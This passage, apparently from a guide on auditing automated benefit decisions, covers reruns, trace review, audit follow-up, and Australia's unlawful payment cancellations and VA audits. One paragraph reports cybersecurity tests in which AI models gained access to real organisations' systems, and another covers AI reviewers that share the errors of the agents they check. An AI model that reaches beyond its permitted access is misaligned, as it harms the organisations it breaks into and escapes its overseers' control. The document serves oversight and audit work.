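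Suppose the office reruns claim 61907 twenty times. The agent closes the claim in 14 reruns, and in the other six it finds the certificate and sends the claim to a reviewer. The route differs from the original in 30% of reruns, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 52%. The interval is wide, but the reruns still show that the outcome depended partly on chance.

Three reruns would be much less informative. If the agent sends this claim to a reviewer 30% of the time, there is a 37% chance (0.7³ + 0.3³) that all three reruns will agree. The office needs 29 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing a route that occurs in 10% of runs.

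If all 20 reruns close the claim, the decision is consistent but still wrong, perhaps because the document tool returns only the first attachment. Mehta found that models took consistent routes to wrong answers on 5.5% to 10% of questions. Taking the majority answer from three runs therefore improved accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better. For three of the four models, this raised accuracy to 87% or 88% but left 38% to 46% of questions unanswered. A claims office could send those cases to staff. The fourth model improved only slightly, so an office should test this method before relying on it.

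If the original decision was right but half the reruns reach a different one, an ordinary audit would pass the claim, even though another person with an identical file might be refused. If a public body's standard requires it to treat like cases alike, I think that inconsistency should count as a finding in its own right.

Reruns are cheap compared with staff time. In Mehta's experiment, three runs cost about 3 to 15 cents. At the same prices, rerunning a random sample of 200 claims five times each would cost $10 to $50, although long claim files would cost more. Recreating the original conditions can be harder. If the supplier has withdrawn the model version that made the decision, the reruns test its replacement.

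### Reviewing every trace or reading a sample

An office can have another language model review every trace, or have people read a sample. Suppose there are 100,000 traces, automated review costs 5 cents each, and a person needs an hour to read one and check it against the file. Automated review of all the traces would cost $5,000, while having people read a sample of 400 would take 400 hours.

Reviewing every run is most valuable when the events sought are rare. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through stored transcripts of tests in which its models tried to break into computer systems. The company began the search on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models had gained access to real organisations'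 systems. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. If there were no others, a random sample of 400 runs would have had about a 1.7% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 95% chance would have required a sample of about 55,000. Anthropic does not explain how much of the review was automated, but people could hardly have read that many transcripts in a week. It was also looking for something specific, internet access from tests that should have had none, which is easier to search for than an unlawful closure.

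Automated review is weaker if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agent. Bai and colleagues found that 107 of the 170 silent failures in their study came from 26 tasks. On each of those tasks, at least three of the seven systems produced the same type of security weakness. The systems all used the same model, but they also had similar instructions and identical tasks, so the study cannot establish which of these caused the overlap. An office that uses one model both to decide claims and to review them should still expect some shared errors.

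Auditing with a different model may help, but not if that model relies on the same faulty document tool. Human reviewers who work only from the trace have the same problem, so both the model and the reviewers need access to the original documents.

The reviewing software can have its own faults. Wu added a daily language-model reviewer that found real problems, including an invented claim in the assistant's output and two bugs in itself. One of its faults led it to report wrongly that a text had been cut short. Wu recommends deliberately introducing errors to check that each safeguard detects them. This method had already exposed 67 automated checks that had passed for months because they contained no working test.

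For the claims office, I would start with simple checks that need no language model, such as whether the agent opened every attachment, whether each promised letter exists, and whether the status matches the last successful tool call. A language model can then compare the agent's explanation with its actions, and people can read random samples of both flagged and unflagged traces.

The unflagged sample is an elusion test (see "Choosing which cases to audit"). Suppose automated review flags 3,000 of 100,000 traces, and human reviewers find wrong decisions in 120 of 200 sampled flagged traces. That suggests 1,800 wrong decisions among the flagged traces. The reviewers also find wrong decisions in 8 of 400 sampled unflagged traces, or 2%, which suggests another 1,940 among the 97,000 unflagged traces. By these estimates, automated review caught about 48% of the wrong decisions, before any correction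 for human reviewers' mistakes (see "Deciding whether a sampled decision was right"). Allowing only for sampling error in the unflagged sample, the true share could be from about 32% to 65%.

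## Turning audit findings into changes in oversight

Suppose the claims office's auditors report that 20 of 400 closed claims should have gone to a reviewer. The software closed them because it reads only the first attachment, and the auditors estimate that it wrongly closes about 500 claims a year. Claimants gain nothing from the report until somebody stops the wrongful closures, finds the people who missed out on a decision, and repairs the software. Those jobs usually belong to different managers, and each can assume that another is doing the work.

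### From finding to closure

The office could divide the work like this.

| Step | Who should decide | What they need before moving on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate the severity | A lawyer and someone who knows the claimants' circumstances, together with the software's owners | An estimate of how many people the fault affects, how badly, and whether it is still running |
| Stop or limit the faulty step | The senior official responsible for the decisions | A count showing that the software has made no more of these decisions |
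| Run a lookback | The same official, with the auditors checking the search | A list of everyone the fault could have reached since its first day |
| Repair past cases | Staff with the power to change decisions and pay arrears | A new decision or payment for each person, and a letter that explains it |
| Fix the cause | The owners of the software and of the rules, together | Test cases that failed before the repair and pass after it |
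| Add a log field or alert | The monitoring team | A planted error that sets off the alert |
| Audit again | The auditors | A random sample of decisions made after the repair |
| Close the finding | The auditors, or another body outside the team that made the repair | The evidence from every earlier step |

The number of errors alone is a poor guide to severity. Thousands of internal sheets in the wrong order matter less than 500 people left without a decision on their benefits. Severity also depends on whether the people affected can notice the error, because a claimant who believes a mistaken closure letter will not complain.

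An organization can usually stop a faulty step without switching off the whole system. The claims office could send a claim to a reviewer whenever the software is about to close it and the upload has a second attachment. If 3,000 of the 10,000 closures a year meet those conditions and each check takes ten minutes, the checks would add 500 hours of work a year, or about ten hours a week.

The same condition determines which past cases staff need to recheck. The auditors found 20 people, but the office has to find the other 480 or so from that year, and everyone from earlier years. If the software has had the fault for three years, staff need to check about 9,000 closed claims. Some faults go back further than most organisations keep detailed logs. Austaxpolicy describes how Services Australia unlawfully divided people's wages between payment fortnights from about 2003 to December 2020.

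The office should choose its target error rate for the second audit before drawing the sample. Finding no errors in 59 closures would show only that the error rate is now below the earlier estimate of 5%, while finding none in 299 would show that it is below 1% (see "Choosing which cases to audit"). At 45 minutes per closure, the larger sample takes about 224 hours instead of 44, so a manager who has not committed to a target will be tempted to stop at 59.

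In the European Union, some of these steps will be legal duties for high-risk AI systems. Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires an organisation that uses such a system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the supervising authority without undue delay. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, to the authority. The report is generally due within 15 days of the provider or the user organisation becoming aware of the incident. Article 26(5) has the same delayed start as the Act's logging duties (see "What routine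 logs record and which failures they show").

The words "reason to think" matter, because an organisation that waits for certainty can go on making unlawful decisions for months.

### How Australia's payment cancellations became unlawful

In Australia, people who receive income support while looking for work usually have to attend appointments, apply for jobs and complete other tasks. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in July 2018, sets penalties for those who repeatedly fail to do so. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia makes the payments and applies the penalties. Both rely on a largely automated system that runs on fixed rules.

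Someone with enough recorded failures enters a "penalty zone". The first failure in that zone costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After a third, the person loses the payment for four weeks and has to reapply.

Until 8 April 2022, an official at Services Australia only had to judge whether the person had a reasonable excuse for the third failure. If not, the law required the official to cancel the payment. An amendment that took effect that day changed the law's "must" to "may", so the official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. It might not be if, for example, the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

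The software stayed the same. As soon as an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, it cancelled the payment, and the officials did not consider the second question either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concluded that these cancellations were unlawful. There were 985 of them, affecting 964 people, before the department paused them on 4 July 2024. (Anyone who copies the text of the report may get 9,642 people, because a footnote marked "2" follows the number 964.)

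The two agencies had thought the amendment would change nothing. The employment department told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to "better reflect existing practice and procedures". The department's policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. Services Australia asked in April 2021 about the removal of "must", and described a meeting on the draft as "critically important". After the meeting, the department repeated that it expected no changes to the process, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

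### Why quality checks missed it

The employment department tested new software releases against its business rules, reviewed individual cases and trained decision-makers, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman was not satisfied that the software tests compared the system with the law. Services Australia's quality checkers did assess whether legislation supported each decision. But the agency believed that its automatic cancellations were lawful, so the checkers were unlikely to question them.

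Every cancellation lacked the second judgement, so an auditor could have found the fault in April 2022 by comparing a single cancellation file with the amended section of the law.

Regular checks did find other faults, where the software departed from its own rules. Two errors had kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long. The department released repairs in August and September 2023, but these caused a third error, which wrongly applied 99 penalties to 73 people. Routine checks found that error in February 2024. The office that repairs its software should expect the repair to cause similar errors, and should audit cases the original fault did not affect as well as those it did.

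The first of these errors also shows how a finding can stall before anyone rates its severity. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a review the employment department commissioned, describes two faults as undetected for more than five years. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that the department's IT staff identified the first error in April 2020. Both accounts could be right if the IT staff knew of it and those responsible for checking penalties did not. The department's assurance work uncovered the wrongful penalties in July 2023.

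### Ten months between the warning and the pause

Nobody found the unlawful cancellations through a planned check. Outside lawyers noticed the problem while advising the employment department on something else.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| September 2023 | The outside lawyers warn that the cancellations may be unlawful |
| March 2024 | The department receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | The department's Secretary, its most senior official, pauses the cancellations without a public announcement |
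| September 2024 | The department receives the final advice |
| 27 November 2024 | Its staff brief the Ombudsman's office |
| 26 February 2025 | The Secretary tells a Senate committee that the fault may have affected 964 people |
| 5 June 2025 | The department begins to contact them |

The department took almost six weeks to make its first formal request for advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman did not decide whether the department should have paused the cancellations in September 2023, but concluded that the department knew enough to act once it had the draft advice in March 2024. By waiting, the department passed the risk to job seekers.

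The published reports do not give monthly figures, but at the average rate of about 36 cancellations a month, roughly 350 followed the first warning and more than 100 followed the draft advice. A pause would have let some people keep payments that the department could lawfully have stopped. A wrongful cancellation left someone who was probably already below the poverty line without income for four weeks. The department should therefore have paused cancellations while the lawyers worked, starting no later than March.

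A pause in automated decisions also needs checking. On 24 September 2024, the Secretary also paused cancellations under another section of the law, which covers people who do not get back in touch within four weeks of a notice. Deloitte reports that the system still cancelled 45 people's payments under that section between October and December, separate from the 964. A daily count of these cancellations, with an alert for any number above zero, would have revealed the failure after the first one.

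### What Deloitte could and could not confirm

Deloitte examined whether the whole framework worked as the law and policy intended, and said it could not give assurance that it did. The department supplied documents listing more than 370 business rules in the software, but did not consistently link the rules to the law or policy behind them. Some rules concerned people's obligations, and others only kept the software running. To find out how the system had handled a particular person, staff had to work backwards from its code and records.

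An auditor who wants to compare an automated decision with the law needs a record of which law each software rule applies. If the department had recorded "section 42AF(2)" beside the rule that cancelled payments, someone updating the rules in 2022 could have searched for every rule that depended on the amended section. The claims office could do the same with a register of each software rule, the law it applies, and the date a lawyer last compared the two.

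Deloitte also argued against suspending the whole framework. It counted 1,326 people harmed by identified defects over five years, compared this with more than 640,000 cases in an average month, and calculated an error rate below 0.01%. But those 1,326 people were harmed by the three defects the department had found by May 2024 (1,165, 73 and 88 people), so the count leaves out the 964 unlawful cancellations. It also leaves out the 45 later cancellations, as Deloitte acknowledges, and any harm from undiscovered faults.

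More importantly, most of those monthly cases never involved a possible cancellation. At the step where the law had changed, the error rate was apparently 100%. Deloitte's conclusion is still reasonable, because a fault in one step is a reason to stop that step, and the department has a legal duty to run the rest. But an office that judged severity by the overall error rate would have let the cancellations continue.

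### Repairing the past decisions

The employment department reviewed the cases of all 964 people. It offered compensation only if staff concluded that they would not have cancelled the person's payment if they had considered that person's circumstances at the time. In *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman judged this approach unfair. By 1 December 2025, the department had recommended compensation for 651 people, and 604 had received a total of A$872,964.

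That is about A$1,445 each, close to four weeks of the main unemployment payment at its lowest rate. People who had also borrowed money or paid penalties on missed bills had to make a separate claim. Anyone the department refused had to supply more information about events up to three years old. The department's first letter to them did not include the date of the unlawful cancellation.

The department had a reason to examine each case, because the government scheme it used compensates people for actual loss. Officials might lawfully have cancelled some of the payments, but nobody had made that judgement at the time, and Deloitte received no records of human decision-making. Reviewers therefore had to guess what a colleague would have decided, from files not compiled for that purpose.

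Paying everyone the same minimum would have cost about A$450,000 more, if the remaining 313 people had received the same average amount. The department would have avoided some of the review work and could have examined larger losses individually. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had already suggested large-scale repair as an alternative to reviewing each case.

VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) takes the opposite approach to a similar problem. It examines cases in which US Department of Veterans Affairs staff reduced or stopped a veteran's disability payments. In one, staff proposed to cut a rating for a heart condition from 100% to 10% because an earlier decision had been a clear mistake, but the letter told the veteran that the condition had improved. VA OIG counted the lost money, about $26,600 over 2024 and 2025, as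 an underpayment. The veteran remains entitled to the higher rate until the department sends a correct letter and waits for a reply, even if the cut later proves justified.

VA OIG's approach is fairer to someone whose income has stopped, because the organisation bears the cost of its own unlawful procedure. It also gives the organisation a reason to correct the procedure quickly.

### Restarting the cancellations

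In August 2026, the employment department's current Secretary, Simon Duggan, promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* to restart each paused penalty only when he was satisfied that it would operate lawfully. The department says two powers came back into use on 26 October 2026. One lets the system cancel payments when people do not get back in touch within four weeks, and the other suspends payments to people who refuse work. The cancellations that affected the 964 people remain on hold until early 2027, while the department adds more human decision-making.

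DEWR also began a wider compensation programme in October 2026. The department uses its own data to identify people likely to qualify and invites them to claim, including for non-financial loss. This addresses part of the Ombudsman's criticism, though people still have to claim.

In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) objects that the department has not adequately shown how it will prevent unlawful decisions. Four other organisations joined the statement, and all five sit on the department's advisory group for the framework. They say the department cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year under the rules it has now brought back.

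If cancellations return to that level, about 1,500 a week, an error rate of 1% would affect about 800 people a year. The department could learn a good deal by checking 299 of the first week's cancellations against the law. Ideally, someone outside the department would draw the sample and publish the result.

### Turning a finding into a monitor

VA OIG's audit of reduced disability payments also shows how auditors can turn a fault found by reading files into an automatic check. Staff made these errors, but software can make the same kind of error when it closes a case too soon.

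Before the veterans' department reduces a payment, it must propose the reduction to the veteran and allow 60 days for a response. It waits five more days for evidence to arrive, then makes a final decision. An electronic tracking item should stay open until staff have finished. If they close it early, they get no reminder to make the final decision, and the old payment continues.

VA OIG sampled 229 of about 27,100 proposals whose tracking items staff had closed in 2024. It estimated that about 9,300 cases contained at least one error. In about 410, staff proposed a reduction but never acted on it because someone had wrongly closed the tracking item. In one case, a veteran's lung cancer had improved, and staff proposed to cut the disability rating from 100% to 30%. After a colleague cancelled the tracking item, the department overpaid the veteran about $43,000 over 16 months.

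The department already knew about the problem in March 2024, when its quality staff told regional offices that they had found an alarming number of such closures. The staff advised the offices to remind new employees about the final step, but nobody followed up. VA OIG then examined 20 cases from January to September 2025 that had no recorded date for a final decision, and nine had no final decision at all.

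VA OIG recommended an automated report that would regularly list unfinished cases, and the department agreed to build it. The report could apply three tests to each record:

1. Staff have proposed a reduction.
2. There is no final decision.
3. There is no open tracking item.

A case that meets all three criteria has probably dropped out of the process. The report can check every case with almost no work because nobody has to determine whether the veteran's condition has improved.

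The list will include some false alarms. Of the 20 cases from 2025, 11 had a final decision even though the date field was empty. Some of those decisions may have come after VA OIG drew the data. Staff have to work through the list, and the department should track how many of the cases are real, because staff will soon stop reading the list if most are false alarms.

The report also cannot detect a letter that gives the wrong reason, because the record still looks complete. VA OIG estimated that about 4,000 cases had faulty notices, almost ten times the number of reductions lost through early closure. It recommended standard letters to address the faulty notices, but people will still have to read a sample of the letters.

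The claims office can also monitor for the attachment fault by logging how many attachments the software received and how many it read, and setting an alert for any claim closed when the two numbers differ. The office can test the alert with a fictitious claim.

### Changing how often and how much to audit

An audit's result should affect the date of the next one. If a fault causes the claims office to wrongly close about ten claims a week, and it starts just after an annual audit, it can affect about 500 people before the next audit. With quarterly audits, the number falls to about 125. The office could move to quarterly audits after a serious finding and return to annual ones after four clean results in a row.

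Some events should prompt an audit regardless of the schedule. A change in the law is the clearest example, as the Australian cancellations show. Others include a new software version, a new supplier, or a new form for claimants. The first sample after such a change can be small if it is meant to catch faults that affect every decision.

Detecting a fault that affects only some cases takes a bigger sample. After the attachment finding, the auditors could examine 299 closures with several attachments and keep a separate random sample of the rest. If they examined only closures with attachments, they could miss other faults. The office should not shrink the random sample just because it has added an alert, since the alert covers only the fault it was built for.

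### Giving staff the power to overrule the system

Officials at Services Australia had the legal power not to cancel a payment, but the software had no step where they could use it. A policy allowing staff to override the system would have made little difference.

The software needs to display the second question separately, wait for the official's answer, and store the reasons. That would also create the record that Deloitte could not obtain. Auditors could then check whether officials were using their judgement or giving the same answer every time.

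Officials also need enough information to make the decision. Before people reach the penalty zone, Services Australia assesses whether they are capable of meeting their obligations. It relies partly on information from the private companies the government pays to help people find work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that these companies often passed on little detail. Between July and September 2024, 61% of findings that someone was not capable relied on information the person had only just disclosed. People who found it hard to explain their circumstances to a stranger were at a disadvantage.

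The second report therefore recommends that the employment department study how often officials overturn the companies' decisions, and send the companies the results. A company with a high overturn rate may have careless staff, or it may not be asking about illness, housing or violence at home. The rate alone doesn't show which, so someone has to read some of the overturned cases.

If an audit finds that staff rightly override a system in one kind of case, the office should let them do so without a supervisor's approval and consider removing that kind of case from automation. If many overrides are wrong, a second signature may help, but only for the types of override where auditors found errors. Requiring one for every override would also discourage correct overrides.

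### How follow-up fails

An organisation can close a recommendation without solving the problem, for instance if it checks only whether training took place. The veterans' department told VA OIG about new training videos while the auditors were still discussing their findings. VA OIG watched the videos and found that the first batch covered other subjects and the second did not address the faults.

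VA OIG's terms for closing recommendations are not entirely consistent. In its summary, it requires sufficient evidence that the department has strengthened the process and addressed the risks, but in its response to the department's comments, it requires only evidence of "progress in addressing the identified issues", which is a weak test for a fault that affects payments. For the automated report, better evidence would be a list of the cases it found, the outcome of each, and a new sample in which auditors find no cases that the report missed.

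An agency can also accept a recommendation without carrying it out. A 2022 law required the head of Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations to set out protections for people who use its digital services. In August 2025, the department accepted the Commonwealth Ombudsman's recommendation to do this, but it still describes the document as a draft. The department had delayed it to wait for a government-wide policy on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have issued the protections and revised them later, which would at least have given people something to rely on.

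An office can also remove a finding by changing the standard. This can be legitimate, as when the office drops a rule that helps nobody, such as one about the order of an internal sheet. But the people who own the software should not decide that its behaviour is now correct. Any change should be public, have a lawyer's approval, and apply only to later decisions, so that people whom the office treated unlawfully under the old rule still get a remedy. The Australian amendment was an attempt to fit the law to existing practice, but Parliament passed something broader and the department did not notice.

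Auditors may also depend on the organisation they audit. The employment department commissioned Deloitte's review and supplied many of the documents. The work was advisory and did not follow Australian auditing standards. Deloitte reissued its report in September 2025 to correct faulty citations and an inaccurate summary of a court case, and said the changes did not affect its findings. Deloitte was still critical, rating the framework "not effective" on all three questions it assessed. But readers have to trust that the department handed over the right evidence, and an ombudsman with legal powers of investigation is better placed to demand it.

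Internal auditors can have some of the same independence if they choose their own samples, see the original documents, and report to someone who does not run the system. They also need the power to keep a finding open when the system's owner wants to close it.

### Cost, delay and the burden of audits

These steps are expensive. The Point (2026) reports that the Australian government set aside A$44 million, mostly for human decision-makers, to fix known problems in the compliance framework. That is about 50 times what the 604 people had received in compensation by December 2025, although the money covers much more than their cases. A smaller organisation might reasonably conclude that ending the automation would be cheaper.

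Repairs are also slow. If the last penalties return in early 2027, the earliest pause will have lasted about two and a half years. According to Shepparton News, Duggan told a Senate committee that the remaining parts were more complex to restore. Supporters of the penalties can fairly object that Parliament passed a law and the department has not been applying all of it. Critics can reply that the law also required officials to consider each person's circumstances, which the department failed to do for more than two years. The long pause therefore results from the original fault as much as from the audit.

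Audits also take time from people who would otherwise handle cases. The extra review that VA OIG recommended for every final decision that corrects a clear mistake will slow down correct decisions as well as faulty ones. The automated report takes much less work, because staff look only at the cases it lists. An office should prefer automated reports where a log can detect the fault, and reserve extra review for faults that appear only in the documents.

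Delays in correcting errors also cost money. VA OIG estimated that the errors it found would cause at least $964,000 a month in improper payments, including both overpayments and underpayments to veterans, until the department corrected them. An office with more open findings than it can handle could estimate the monthly cost of each error and the number of people losing income because of it, then start with the errors that do the most harm.
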